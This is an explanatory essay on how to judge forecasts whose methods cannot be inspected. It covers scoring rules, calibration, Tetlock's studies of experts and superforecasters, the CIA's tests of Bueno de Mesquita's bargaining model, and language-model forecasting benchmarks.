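# Trusting forecasts whose methods cannot be inspected, from pundits to language models

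## What makes a forecast opaque, and how is its accuracy measured?

A probability forecast is a numerical estimate of how likely an event is, such as a 70% chance that a ceasefire lasts until June. Governments and companies get these forecasts from political commentators, from consultancies that sell the output of proprietary models, from superforecasters (people picked for their top accuracy in forecasting tournaments) and, in the last few years, from AI systems built on large language models. Many of these forecasts are opaque, meaning that the user cannot examine the method behind them because it is secret, tacit or too complex to follow. The user can sometimes examine the source's track record instead, which is the scored results of forecasts it made before anyone knew the outcomes.

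Suppose a port authority must decide whether to reroute cargo ahead of a possible dock strike. Rerouting costs $500,000, and a strike that catches the cargo in port costs $1 million, so rerouting pays if the chance of a strike is above 50%. A source with an excellent record but no explanation puts the chance at 70%. A documented statistical model, whose data and equations anyone can read but which has no record, puts it at 40%. The two forecasts lead to opposite decisions. The authority's staff can inspect the model and adjust its estimate if they notice, for example, that it leaves out a change in the union's leadership. They can judge the 70% only by the source's record, so they need to know exactly what "excellent" means before they trust that forecast over a method they can inspect.

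### Secrecy, tacit judgement and complexity

A consultancy that keeps its model secret has its method written down as code, data and a list of assumptions, which its own staff can read. It withholds the method because a customer who had the model might stop paying for the forecasts, or because a competitor would copy it. If the model is simple enough to follow, disclosure would remove almost all of this opacity, because an outsider with the code and data could rerun the forecast, change an assumption and look for errors. A confidentiality agreement may let an auditor do this without exposing the model to customers or competitors.

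An expert who forecasts by judgement may have nothing comparable to disclose. The philosopher Polanyi wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that "there are things that we know but cannot tell." A cyclist can ride well with an entirely wrong idea of how they keep their balance, and Polanyi thought that a doctor who recognises a disease at the bedside relies on the same sort of knowledge. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect life-threatening infections in infants before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not explain how they did it. In structured interviews about specific incidents, researchers identified a range of cues, some of them absent from the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings, which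 became the basis of a training programme. Tacit judgement can therefore be disclosed, but doing so takes a research project, and nobody can be sure how much of the skill the list of cues captures.

An outsider can also model a person's judgments with an equation that can be inspected. In a 1970 experiment that Kahneman and Klein recount, Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to classify patients as psychotic or neurotic from their scores on the 11 scales of a personality test, then fitted an equation to predict each clinician's answers. On new cases, the equations were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated because, unlike people, they don't judge the same evidence differently on different days. This method worked because every clinician saw the same 11 scores. It is hard to do the same for someone who forecasts a dock strike from news reports, conversations and memory, because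 nobody can list the inputs.

A neural network is opaque because it is complex. Its method is fully recorded in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and some developers publish them. A reader could inspect every weight and still not learn why the network answered 70% rather than 40%. According to the International AI Safety Report 2026, quoted in Computer Weekly, the behaviour of general-purpose models is often difficult to predict "even for developers". Interpretability research tries to reverse-engineer what trained networks compute. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) notes that the field's established methods need access to a network's internal states, usually while it runs. Useful disclosure would therefore require permission to run and probe the system, plus methods that are still being developed. Most commercial language models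 are also secret, and publishing their weights would remove the secrecy but leave them just as complex.

Language models write out their reasoning in ordinary prose, which users may mistake for an explanation of how the model reached its forecast. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind use interpretability tools to look for discrepancies between the reasoning a model communicates and its internal state. The same doubt applies to human experts. Kahneman and Klein warn that researchers cannot expect people to explain accurately why they made a decision. A written rationale from a model or a person can contain facts worth checking, but it does not let readers inspect the method.

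### Questions that can be settled

Scoring a forecaster doesn't require inspecting its methods, but it does require questions with definite answers. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) define a forecasting question as a yes-or-no statement with a resolution rule, which names the source that determines the outcome. One of their questions, dated July 1, 2026, is whether the first estimate of UK economic growth for the second quarter will exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter. The Office for National Statistics release of August 13 resolves the question, meaning that it settles the outcome under rules fixed in advance.

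The word "first" matters there because statistical offices revise their figures. Good Judgment Open is a public forecasting site run by the company Good Judgment. Under the rules in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, the initial release decides the outcome unless a question specifies otherwise. Metaculus, another forecasting platform, likens resolution criteria to a legal contract. Its example of a poor question is "When will the United States collapse?", and it suggests asking instead about the country's score in a named report on political freedom. Metaculus resolves a question as ambiguous if the facts stay unclear, and annuls it if a key assumption behind it fails. Nobody gets a score in either case.

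These rules are sensible, but they make a track record depend on the judgment of whoever settles the questions. A firm that settles its own forecasting questions could improve its record by voiding those that would count against it. The port authority should ask who settled the questions behind that "excellent" record and how many were voided.

### Scoring rules

The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an event that happened counts as 1 and an event that did not counts as 0:

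Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here N is the number of questions, p is the stated probability and o is the outcome. Lower scores are better. Perfect foresight scores 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. If the dock strike happens, the 70% forecast scores 0.09 and the 40% forecast scores 0.36. If it doesn't, they score 0.49 and 0.16. Neither result would show which probability was right, because events with a 40% chance happen quite often, so only an average over many questions is very informative.

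Published scores come in two versions. Good Judgment Open adds the squared errors for "yes" and for "no", so its scale runs from 0 to 2, and a 70% forecast of an event that happens scores 0.18, twice the figure above. A reader who compares records from different places has to check which version each uses.

The Brier score is a strictly proper scoring rule, which in the definition of Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the probability they really hold. The proof is short. Someone who believes that the chance is p, but states f, expects a score of

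p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

and the last term disappears only when f equals p. Many plausible rules fail this test. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* considers a rule that simply awards the probability placed on the actual outcome. Asked whether a fair die will show a six, a forecaster under that rule averages 0.72 points by stating the true 17% and 0.80 by stating 5%, so the rule rewards exaggeration. The remaining term, p(1 − p), is the error that even a forecaster with exactly the right probability cannot avoid. It is 0.21 for an event with a true chance of 70% and close to zero for a near certainty, so an easy set of questions produces good scores for everyone.

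Metaculus uses the logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It is also proper. The best possible score is 0, and worse forecasts score further below it. The main practical difference is how it treats extreme confidence. Moving from 99% to 99.9% raises the score by about 0.009 if the event happens and lowers it by about 2.3 if it does not. A forecast of 0% for an event that happens scores minus infinity. Metaculus therefore restricts yes-or-no forecasts to the range from 0.1% to 99.9%.

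### Ten questions, two forecasters

Take ten questions about a kind of event that has happened 40% of the time in the past, and let four of the ten happen. Forecaster A states 40% every time. Forecaster B states 90% on five questions, four of which turn out "yes", and 10% on the other five, all of which turn out "no". Their Brier scores are:

A: (4 × 0.6² + 6 × 0.4²) / 10 = 0.24

B: (4 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1²) / 10 = 0.09

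Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A is perfectly calibrated, because the events A put at 40% happened 40% of the time. B is slightly off, because the events B put at 90% happened 80% of the time and the events B put at 10% never happened. B still has a much better score, because B's forecasts separate the events that happened from those that did not, an ability called discrimination that A lacks entirely.

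A standard decomposition splits the Brier score into miscalibration, minus discrimination, plus the uncertainty of the questions themselves. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) applies it to language models. (Statisticians call discrimination "resolution", which is unrelated to how a question resolves.) B's miscalibration is the squared gap between stated and observed frequency, which is 0.1² in both groups. B's discrimination is the squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall 40%, which is 0.4² in both. The uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 for both forecasters.

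| | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score | Average log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | −0.67 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.09 | −0.33 |

The choice of scoring rule can reverse the ranking. If B had stated 99.9% instead of 90% on those five forecasts, the one miss among them would have raised B's Brier score only to 0.105, still far better than A's, but it would have lowered B's log score to −0.74, worse than A's. The log score is the better guide for a user whom a single confident mistake could ruin.

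Calibration still matters to someone who acts on the number. Wang and colleagues note that a forecaster with good discrimination can score well while being overconfident, and that the probability itself must be right when a decision weighs it against costs. If rerouting were worthwhile only above an 85% chance of a strike, the port authority would reroute when it shouldn't if it took B's 90% at face value, because events B rates at 90% happen 80% of the time. But a user with a long enough record can correct this by reading B's 90% as 80%, without seeing B's method. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports that several language models scored worse than a constant 50%, mainly through poor calibration, although their discrimination was better than chance. A standard rescaling of their probabilities corrected much of the miscalibration and, by construction,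 left their discrimination unchanged. No rescaling could make A's forecasts useful, and a forecaster can pass a calibration test without knowing anything about the subject.

### Skill against a baseline

A forecaster can get a Brier score of 0.09 without any skill. Someone who always states 10% for events that happen one time in ten scores 0.09, but tells the user only the past frequency. A forecaster's score should therefore be compared with that of a baseline, a simple or freely available forecast that a source must beat to add anything. The skill score is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's Brier score to the baseline's. With the past frequency as baseline, B's skill is 1 − 0.09/0.24, or about 0.63, while the skill of the person who always states 10% is zero. In *Identifiability of Neologism Dynamics from Aggregate Corpus Counts* (2026), a statistical study of how new words spread, a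 model with a Brier score of 0.067 had a skill of only 0.24, because a constant forecast would have scored about 0.09.

Li and colleagues found a similar gap between apparent and actual skill when they gave language models questions from the prediction market Polymarket, without search tools or market prices. On events after the models' training data ended, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. But always forecasting the base rate scored about 0.216, so the models' error was only about 11% to 15% lower. This comparison is slightly unfair to the models because the researchers calculated the base rate from the outcomes of the same questions, and no forecaster could have known it exactly beforehand.

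The choice of baseline can make the same record look strong or weak. Metaculus publishes a score that compares yes-or-no forecasts with a constant 50%, which is easy to beat when most questions resolve "no". Good Judgment Open ranks people by their difference from the crowd's median score, which is usually much harder to beat. For the port authority, the baseline should be the best estimate it could have got for free, such as the share of similar disputes that ended in strikes, or a market price if one exists.

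ForecastBench, a public leaderboard of human and AI forecasters that the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute runs, reports accuracy on a scale of its own:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

On this index, perfect foresight scores 100, always answering 50% scores 50, and complete confidence in the wrong answer every time scores 0. Forecaster A gets 51 and forecaster B gets 70. ForecastBench reported a score of 68.9 for superforecasters. The economist Harford (2026) explains in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that a person would get the same score by putting 68.9% on every event that happened and 31.1% on every event that did not. The index is not the percentage of questions answered correctly. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, who introduced it, point out in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* that someone who stated 51% for every event that happened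 and 49% for every other would be on the right side each time but score just 51. They first called the index strictly proper, but withdrew the claim in March 2026 after readers objected. The index rewards exaggeration on a single question, though the distortion is already small with ten independent questions. The formula also has no baseline, so someone who always states 10% for one-in-ten events gets the same 70 as B. ForecastBench adjusts its Brier scores for the difficulty of the questions, which partly solves this problem.

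A live test asks a forecaster questions before anyone knows the answers. The outcome therefore cannot influence the forecast, but the forecast cannot be scored until the events are settled. A backtest asks about past events, and the forecaster is supposed to use only information from before the outcome. The forecast can be scored immediately, but later information can get into it, a problem called temporal leakage.

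## What happened when pundits and superforecasters were scored?

The longest live test of political experts began in the mid-1980s, when the psychologist Philip Tetlock recruited 284 people whose work included commenting or advising on politics and economics. He asked them for probabilities on questions inside and outside their own fields, then waited for the outcomes. By 2003 he had 82,361 forecasts, according to the *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment* (2007). He published the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*.

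According to *Expert Political judgment*, Collins's short summary of the book, each question usually asked the expert for the probabilities of three outcomes, such as GDP growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. Having three probabilities per question probably explains why Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, count only about 28,000 predictions. The experts typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years' experience in their field.

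The average expert did only slightly better than someone who knows nothing and gives each of three outcomes an equal chance, a strategy Gardner and Tetlock compare to a chimpanzee throwing darts. Experts did slightly worse than a crude rule that always predicted more of the same, and formal statistical models did best. In their own field, specialists beat undergraduates but did about the same as well-informed professionals from other fields, according to LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review, *Expert Political Judgment*. Experts were also overconfident. Tetlock said in a Knowledge at Wharton interview, *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, that events to which experts gave a 90% chance happened about 70% of the time.

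Some readers concluded that experts know nothing. The British politician Michael Gove cited the book during the Brexit campaign as a reason to doubt experts. Tetlock called this a "somewhat dangerous misreading" in 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes*. The economist Bryan Caplan argues in Bet On It's *Tackling Tetlock* that the test was unfair because Tetlock left out questions that experts would have found too obvious, so they got no credit for the many things on which their field agrees. Caplan accepts that experts are overconfident about controversial questions, which are usually the ones people want a forecaster to answer.

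Expertise did help on one topic, nuclear proliferation. In 1988 and 1997 Tetlock asked small groups which countries would become declared nuclear powers over the next 5, 10 and 25 years, and in 1997 he also asked which borders would change. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored the answers after the 25 years had passed. Specialists in nuclear proliferation had an average Brier score of 0.034, against 0.057 for everyone else. Specialists in border disputes scored 0.097, no better than the 0.092 of non-specialists. The nuclear result is fragile because only 15 of the 47 forecasters counted as proliferation specialists and only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) changed status.

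### Style, fame and credentials

The average scores in *Expert Political Judgment* hide a difference between two overlapping groups. Tetlock called people who explained most events with one big idea "hedgehogs", and people who drew on many ideas and doubted all of them "foxes". Hedgehogs did worse than random guessing, while foxes did better than that and sometimes better than the extrapolation rule, though not by much. Foxes may have done better partly because they learned more from their mistakes. When a forecast failed, foxes changed their beliefs by 59% of the amount that probability theory required given their earlier statements, while hedgehogs changed theirs by 19%.

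Neither qualifications nor access to classified information separated the two groups. Gardner and Tetlock write that for someone who already reads a good newspaper attentively, the extra predictive value of a doctorate, professorship or Nobel Prize is "disconcertingly close to zero". The forecasters with the most media exposure tended to be the most overconfident. Tetlock's explanation is that a producer will invite an expert who confidently predicts a coup in Saudi Arabia over one who expects the status quo to continue.

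A port authority that hires a labour commentator for a professorship, a television career and a persuasive account of the union's motives therefore relies on two signals that carry little information about accuracy and one that may indicate lower accuracy. The style of an explanation was somewhat informative in Tetlock's data, since hedgehogs tended to write "moreover" where foxes wrote "however", but a fluent writer who knows this result can imitate the foxes' style.

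### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, began a four-year forecasting tournament in which it scored five university teams in the same way. Most questions were about geopolitical events between a month and a year ahead. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* notes that the organisers chose questions for which a reasonable forecast lay between 10% and 90%. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won every year by a wide margin, according to *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, by Mellers, Tetlock and other project members.

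The project also ran randomised experiments. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the first two years and 199 questions. The project started with 2,246 volunteers, who needed at least a bachelor's degree and had to complete about two hours of psychological and political tests. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive training or not, and to work alone, in teams or in a prediction market. The most effective training was a 45-minute module on probability, which taught people to start from the frequency of similar past events, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence.

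After the first year, the researchers took the five best performers from each of 12 experimental conditions. They called these 60 people, roughly the top 2%, superforecasters and put them in five elite teams. The scores below are from the second year. They use the version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, where always answering 50% to a yes-or-no question scores 0.5. The columns group forecasts by how early or late people made them while a question was open.

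| Second-year group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Individuals, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Teams, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Forty-five minutes of training reduced the error of people working alone by about 8%. Working in a team reduced the error of untrained people by 17% in the first week and 38% in the last, after members had had time to share news. The superforecasters' error was lower than that of trained teams by 38% in the first week, 32% in the middle weeks and 56% in the last. Their advantage remained large when the researchers compared scores within each question to allow for people choosing which questions to answer.

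The project's winning forecasts also depended on how statisticians combined individual answers. Their best algorithm gave some forecasters more weight, discounted old forecasts and then "extremized" the result, pushing it away from 50%. If five people each hold a different clue about the dock strike and each say 70%, the average is 70%, but a person who held all five clues would be more confident. One simple way to extremize is to square the odds, which turns 7 to 3 into 49 to 9, or about 84%. This adjustment isn't justified if all five people read the same article, so Tetlock recommends extremizing more when the forecasters' viewpoints are more diverse. Atanasov (2023) cites later work suggesting that forecasters' skill affects a crowd's accuracy more than the method used to collect or combine their answers.

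### Did the advantage last?

Mellers and colleagues found no sign that the 60 fell back towards the average in their second year, as they should have if they had merely been lucky in the first. A follow-up paper, *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, reports that superforecasters kept their accuracy for two years in a row, across hundreds of questions. According to Commoncog's *How the Superforecasters Do It*, which draws on Tetlock's later book *Superforecasting*, about 70% of superforecasters kept the status from one year to the next. If the status had gone to a random 2% of people each year, only about 2% of holders would have kept it.

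This is strong evidence that some people forecast better than others, but it doesn't isolate individual talent. The researchers selected the 60, gave them a flattering title and put them in teams with each other at the same time. No comparison group of equally good first-year performers stayed in ordinary teams, so a boost from the elite teams could have hidden some regression to the mean. The superforecasters also worked much harder, making an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, against 1.6 in regular teams, and answering 95 questions rather than 61. The tournament therefore didn't measure how accurate one former superforecaster would be if a customer hired them to produce a single estimate.

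The advantage also has a limited range. In Edge (2015), Tetlock estimated that superforecasters were about as accurate 400 days ahead as regular forecasters were 80 days ahead. The tournament had no questions about events much further off, and in the earlier studies hardly anyone did appreciably better than chance when forecasting five years ahead.

Most of these figures come from the team that created the superforecasters, whose forecasts the company Good Judgment now sells. IARPA's scoring is an outside check on whether the project won, but not on every claim about why it won.

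### What a rationale reveals

Superforecasters' methods are also opaque, so someone who relies on a 70% forecast from one of them is mostly trusting the procedure that selected people for their good scores on earlier questions. But many forecasters also write rationales. In September 2011 the project asked whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the share of past four-month periods in which such an event had occurred, and lowered their estimates as weeks passed without one. A reader of a rationale that set this out could check the historical count, ask whether the past was a fair guide and notice any recent incident that the forecaster had missed.

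On December 11 a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, and the question resolved "yes". Trained teams scored badly on it, averaging 1.44, which was worse than the 1.31 for untrained people working alone. The rationale for the 20% forecast might still have been sound, but rereading it would not show whether 20% had been the right number.

A rationale usually wouldn't explain why a forecaster chose 20% rather than 12%, because that final step is tacit. An extremized team forecast is even harder to explain, because the published number may be one that no member of the team gave or defended. In the project, people who wrote more comments to their teammates were more accurate, but the correlation was only about 0.2, so the amount of commentary accounted for less than 5% of the variation in scores. Tetlock found in *Expert Political Judgment* that imagining a scenario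 makes people think it more likely, and that the effect grows as the scenario becomes more elaborate. A vivid rationale may therefore raise a reader's confidence without improving the forecast.

Rationales are useful for other purposes. The superforecaster Michael Story recalled that Dominic Cummings, then a senior adviser to the British prime minister, had found explanations of how COVID-19 was spreading more useful than forecasts, because they helped officials work out what they could do about it. Likewise, if the port authority learned that a strike depended on a union vote on a known date, it might be able to postpone its decision until after the vote.

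### Generalists against specialists and intelligence analysts

The most famous claim about superforecasters, that they beat intelligence analysts with access to secrets by 30%, is poorly sourced. *Washingtonian* magazine attributed the figure in January 2015 to what Mellers had "heard", and an earlier version came from an anonymous leak to the *Washington Post*. In *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), a review for the think tank Institute for Progress, Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin traced the claim to an unpublished study. The study found a gap of about 35%, but it combined the two groups' forecasts differently. It weighted the amateurs' forecasts by their past accuracy, while the analysts traded in a prediction market that gave more influence to whoever felt most confident. When Leech and Yagudin looked for a like-for-like comparison, the amateurs' lead shrank to about 10% and was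 not statistically significant.

A correction to the companion post *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* replaces "superforecasters" with "the Good Judgment Project's best-performing aggregation method". Much of the 30% advantage therefore came from good statistics, which the agencies could have applied to their own analysts' forecasts. Yagudin co-leads a group of professional forecasters, so he had no commercial reason to play down the advantage.

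Other comparisons had mixed results. The IFP review describes a project by the forecasting company Hypermind with 217 questions on infectious disease, in which experienced forecasters did 3% better than the average expert, and experts with forecasting experience did best. Metaculus users beat a panel of experts at predicting American COVID-19 cases and deaths. But they did not put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine above 50% until mid-February 2022, although US intelligence had been warning of one since early December. Secret information presumably helped US intelligence, as specialist knowledge seems to have helped with questions on nuclear proliferation.

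Leech and Yagudin conclude that top forecasters have a small average advantage over experts in the fields researchers have studied, and that hardly any data compare the best forecasters with the best experts. They add that forecasters publish scores and most experts don't, so even if the best experts are more accurate, a user can identify an excellent forecaster but may have to settle for an average expert. Experts could remove this disadvantage by publishing scores too.

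### Why analysts resisted scoring

Intelligence analysts have generally not wanted their forecasts scored. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman (2010), in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, a paper from the research organisation MITRE, collected the objections they heard whenever they raised the subject. Some analysts thought scoring was impossible because they write "likely" rather than 80%, nobody may ever learn what happened, and a warning that prompts governments to act can prevent the event it describes. Others thought it undesirable because their job is to give policymakers understanding and options, and because a good analysis can still end in a wrong forecast. They preferred to have colleagues review their reasoning.

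Lehner and colleagues agree that a review is the right way to study a single failure, since one outcome is little evidence. But they object that experts are poor judges of their own record. Tetlock's experts remembered their forecasts as 10 to 15 percentage points closer to the outcome than they had been, so a person who had said 60% might recall 70% after the event happened. Vague wording makes this worse, because an analyst can remember "might happen" as a prediction of either result.

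To show that scoring was feasible, Lehner and colleagues tested ten published products, including the declassified key judgments of two US National Intelligence Estimates. Five readers translated each phrase into a probability. For a statement that outside actors were "not likely" to be a major driver of violence in Iraq, they chose numbers from 70% to 85%. Specialists who had not seen the forecasts then judged what had happened. For the 144 events that the specialists could settle, the readers' probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about 10 percentage points on average. Of the 34 events that readers put at about 80%, 28 occurred. Lehner and colleagues had expected to find that analysts were mistaken about their own accuracy, but reported that the data contradicted this.

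The result is only modest evidence about intelligence agencies, because eight of the ten products came from the commercial publishers Jane's and Stratfor. Some forecasts were also too vague to score. One specialist judged the Iraqi statement false, and another could not answer. Warnings can also prevent the events they describe, and Lehner and colleagues propose measuring this problem by comparing the accuracy of forecasts that could have changed policy with that of forecasts that could not.

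Agencies could avoid the translation step if analysts wrote numbers to begin with. *Value of Precision* found that converting numerical forecasts into verbal categories, including the phrases recommended to intelligence analysts, consistently made them less accurate. But the people who ask for forecasts do not always want accuracy. Gardner and Tetlock recount that the economist Kenneth Arrow, as a young military statistician in the Second World War, found that the army's month-ahead weather forecasts were worthless. His superiors replied that the commanding general knew this but needed the forecasts "for planning purposes".

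## Have secret models earned the accuracy they claim?

One well-documented example is the partly secret forecasting model that Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist at New York University, has developed since the early 1980s. His consultancy charged at least $50,000 for a project on two issues, according to a 2007 magazine profile republished by the Hoover Institution, where he was a senior fellow. The profile also repeats the model's best-known credential, a CIA finding that it was accurate 90% of the time.

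### How the model turns opinions into a forecast

The model predicts how a group of people or governments will settle a single issue. The user puts the possible outcomes on a numerical scale, lists everyone who will try to influence the decision, and gives each actor three numbers: its position on the scale, its influence, and its salience, meaning how important it considers the issue. Specialists supply the numbers. Foreign Policy Blogs' *When will Iran make the Nuclear Bomb?* (2009) quotes a *New York Times* account in which Bueno de Mesquita interviews four or five experts for a forecast. For a forecast about Iran's nuclear technology, experts identified 80 relevant players, according to Science News' *Mathematical Fortune-Telling*.

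Scholz, Calbert and Smith, in *Unravelling Bueno de Mesquita's Group Decision Model*, reprint the inputs for an example he published in 1994. Ten European governments had to agree how many years to wait before applying emission standards to medium-sized cars. Germany wanted 4 years, with an influence of 0.16 and a salience of 80, so its weight (influence times salience) was 12.8. The weights add up as follows:

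| Preferred delay | Governments | Combined weight |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | Germany, Netherlands, Denmark, Luxembourg | 24.8 |
| 7 years | Greece, Belgium, Ireland | 9.3 |
| 10 years | United Kingdom, France, Italy | 33.6 |

In the model, bargaining is a series of contests between pairs of actors. In a contest between Germany and France, each government backs the position closer to its own, with support proportional to its weight and to how much closer that position is. The three governments at 7 years are halfway between the two, so they back neither side. Support totals 24.8 for Germany and 33.6 for France, so Germany's chance of winning is 24.8 / (24.8 + 33.6), or about 42%.

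The model uses these chances and an estimate of each actor's appetite for risk to calculate whether each actor expects to gain by challenging each of the others. If both sides of a pair expect to gain, they come into conflict. If both agree that one has the upper hand, the weaker side gives up some or all of its position. If neither expects to gain, nothing changes. Each actor then accepts one of the proposals it has received and moves to a new position before the next round begins. The forecast after each round is the weighted median, the position that would beat any other in a weighted vote among the governments.

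In the emissions example, Bueno de Mesquita forecast a delay of 8.35 years, or 9.05 if the governments were willing to negotiate a little longer. The actual delay was 8.83 years. Averaging the starting positions with the same weights gives 7.4 years, so the bargaining calculation brought the forecast closer to the truth. However, readers cannot treat this as a live test, because he published the forecast together with the outcome.

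He published the mathematics in papers and books but not the computer code, which belongs to his former firm. According to Scholz and colleagues, he also has not published how he collects and interprets the experts' answers. An outsider can therefore study the theory but cannot reproduce a particular forecast.

### Where the 90% came from

The figure comes from Stanley Feder, a CIA analyst whose 1995 article reported on the agency's use of Policon, his name for Bueno de Mesquita's original model. Feder said in the magazine profile that the agency had tested the model on "scores of issues", making each forecast before the event. Forecasting in advance is a strength of the test, but no more exact count of the issues is available.

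*Judging Judgment* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2010) summarises Feder's results as showing that the model and the experts who supplied its data both pointed in the right direction about 90% of the time, so the 90% does not show that the model beat the analysts. The model was more precise, however. About 60% of its forecasts were exactly right, which Feder compared to hitting a bull's-eye, and the experts managed this about half as often.

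This second result is much better evidence for the model, but it depends on how Feder and his colleagues judged a bull's-eye. Bueno de Mesquita's summary gives no rule for judging one. Feder also said the agency's written analyses, even when right, were vague compared with the model's forecasts. A model that works on a numerical scale has to produce a specific answer, while an analyst can write something as vague as "pressure for reform will grow." The CIA might have closed part of the gap by asking its analysts to choose a point on the same scale.

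Feder added that whenever the model and the experts disagreed, the model was right. This is hard to reconcile with the 90% figure unless the disagreements were rare or concerned only details, because the model and the experts had about the same success rate. Each time the model got the direction right and the experts got it wrong, its rate would have risen above theirs.

The CIA has declassified some of the questions but not the dates when it asked them. Bueno de Mesquita reprints 18 questions to show that they were not easy. Some have clear answers, such as who would win Nicaragua's 1990 election, but others, such as "How much is Mozambique likely to accommodate the West?", do not. Without the date and the exact prediction, an outsider cannot judge how surprising a correct answer was. McKelvey filed a freedom-of-information request with the CIA, titled *Computer Simulations in World Politics*,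 for Policon's source code, manuals and any studies of it. The request's public page listed it as awaiting a response.

### What a hit rate leaves out

A buyer offered a model with a 90% hit rate should ask how many forecasts its owner made, who chose the ones that counted, and how the judges treated vague outcomes. The buyer also needs to know what a simple baseline would have scored, and whether the accuracy came from the model or from the people who supplied its inputs.

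The number of forecasts matters because selective reporting can make almost any record look good. The magazine profile credits Bueno de Mesquita with more than 2,000 predictions, and Feder told Science News that he had used the model well over a thousand times, with the same 90% accuracy. A forecaster who is right half the time will have about 500 successes after 1,000 forecasts and could publish only those. There is no evidence that Feder chose cases in this way, but only a complete list of his forecasts and their outcomes could rule it out.

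Well-known successes cannot replace such a list. In *Fox-Hedging or Knowing*, Bueno de Mesquita (2011) cites a prediction about the Egyptian revolution as a success for his wider theory of how leaders stay in power. In February 2011 he told an interviewer that the unrest was unlikely to spread to oil-rich states such as Libya, where an uprising began that month. Neither case is much evidence about the bargaining model, but a fair record of his forecasts would include both.

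Percentages can also measure different things. The magazine profile reports that a study of 21 European Community decisions found a 97% probability that the predicted outcome occurred. This figure cannot be a simple share of correct forecasts, because 20 out of 21 is 95% and 21 out of 21 is 100%. The profile also quotes Bueno de Mesquita's claim that his firm's lawsuit settlements are on average 40% better than the best result the client's lawyers thought possible. But the lawyers' guess is a weak baseline, since they may have been too pessimistic, and nobody can observe what the same case would have settled for without the model.

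### Tetlock's challenge and the reply

In *Reading tarot on K Street* (2009), Tetlock reviewed Bueno de Mesquita's book *The Predictioneer's Game* and asked for better evidence. He wrote that a 90% hit rate is no great achievement for a meteorologist who predicts that it won't rain in Phoenix, and that anyone can predict every war by predicting war all the time. He thought that beating individual experts was easy, as his own study had shown, and suspected that Bueno de Mesquita's model might do no better than an average of several experts' opinions. But he called the model's record impressive and its author "rare among social scientists in keeping score".

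Bueno de Mesquita replied that he and others had published hundreds of forecasts in academic journals and books, generally before the outcomes were known, and that Tetlock had ignored them. He also compared a newer version of his model with simple baselines. This version adds a fourth input, flexibility, which measures how much an actor values reaching agreement over holding its position.

One comparison used only 1980 data to predict how democratic about 100 countries would be in each year up to 2008, on a scale from 0 to 100. The baseline assumed that no country's score would change.

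| Average error, in points | 1981–1990 | 1991–2000 | 2001–2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 16 | 20 | 19 |
| No change | 8 | 26 | 29 |

The baseline was twice as accurate in the first decade, and the model was better after that. Bueno de Mesquita attributes this to the model being ahead of events and predicting changes that came with the end of the Cold War. But this was a backtest of a newer model he introduced in 2009, when every political scientist knew that many countries had become more democratic after 1989. That knowledge could have affected the model's design even though every input dated from 1980.

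The same exercise shows why a hit rate should be compared with a baseline. The model correctly classified 90 of 98 countries (92%) as having changed their form of government or not. Since 72 of them did change, predicting change for every country would have been right 73% of the time. The model still made far fewer mistakes, 8 rather than 26, but its advantage was smaller than its 92% success rate suggests.

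The other comparison used decisions of the European Union and is closer to what Tetlock had asked for. The political scientist Christopher Achen had found that a weighted average of the governments' starting positions predicted EU decisions about as well as any of the more elaborate models he examined:

Forecast = Σ (influence × salience × position) / Σ (influence × salience)

Bueno de Mesquita tested his newer model against this average and against the weighted median of the starting positions. The figures are average errors on a scale from 0 to 100.

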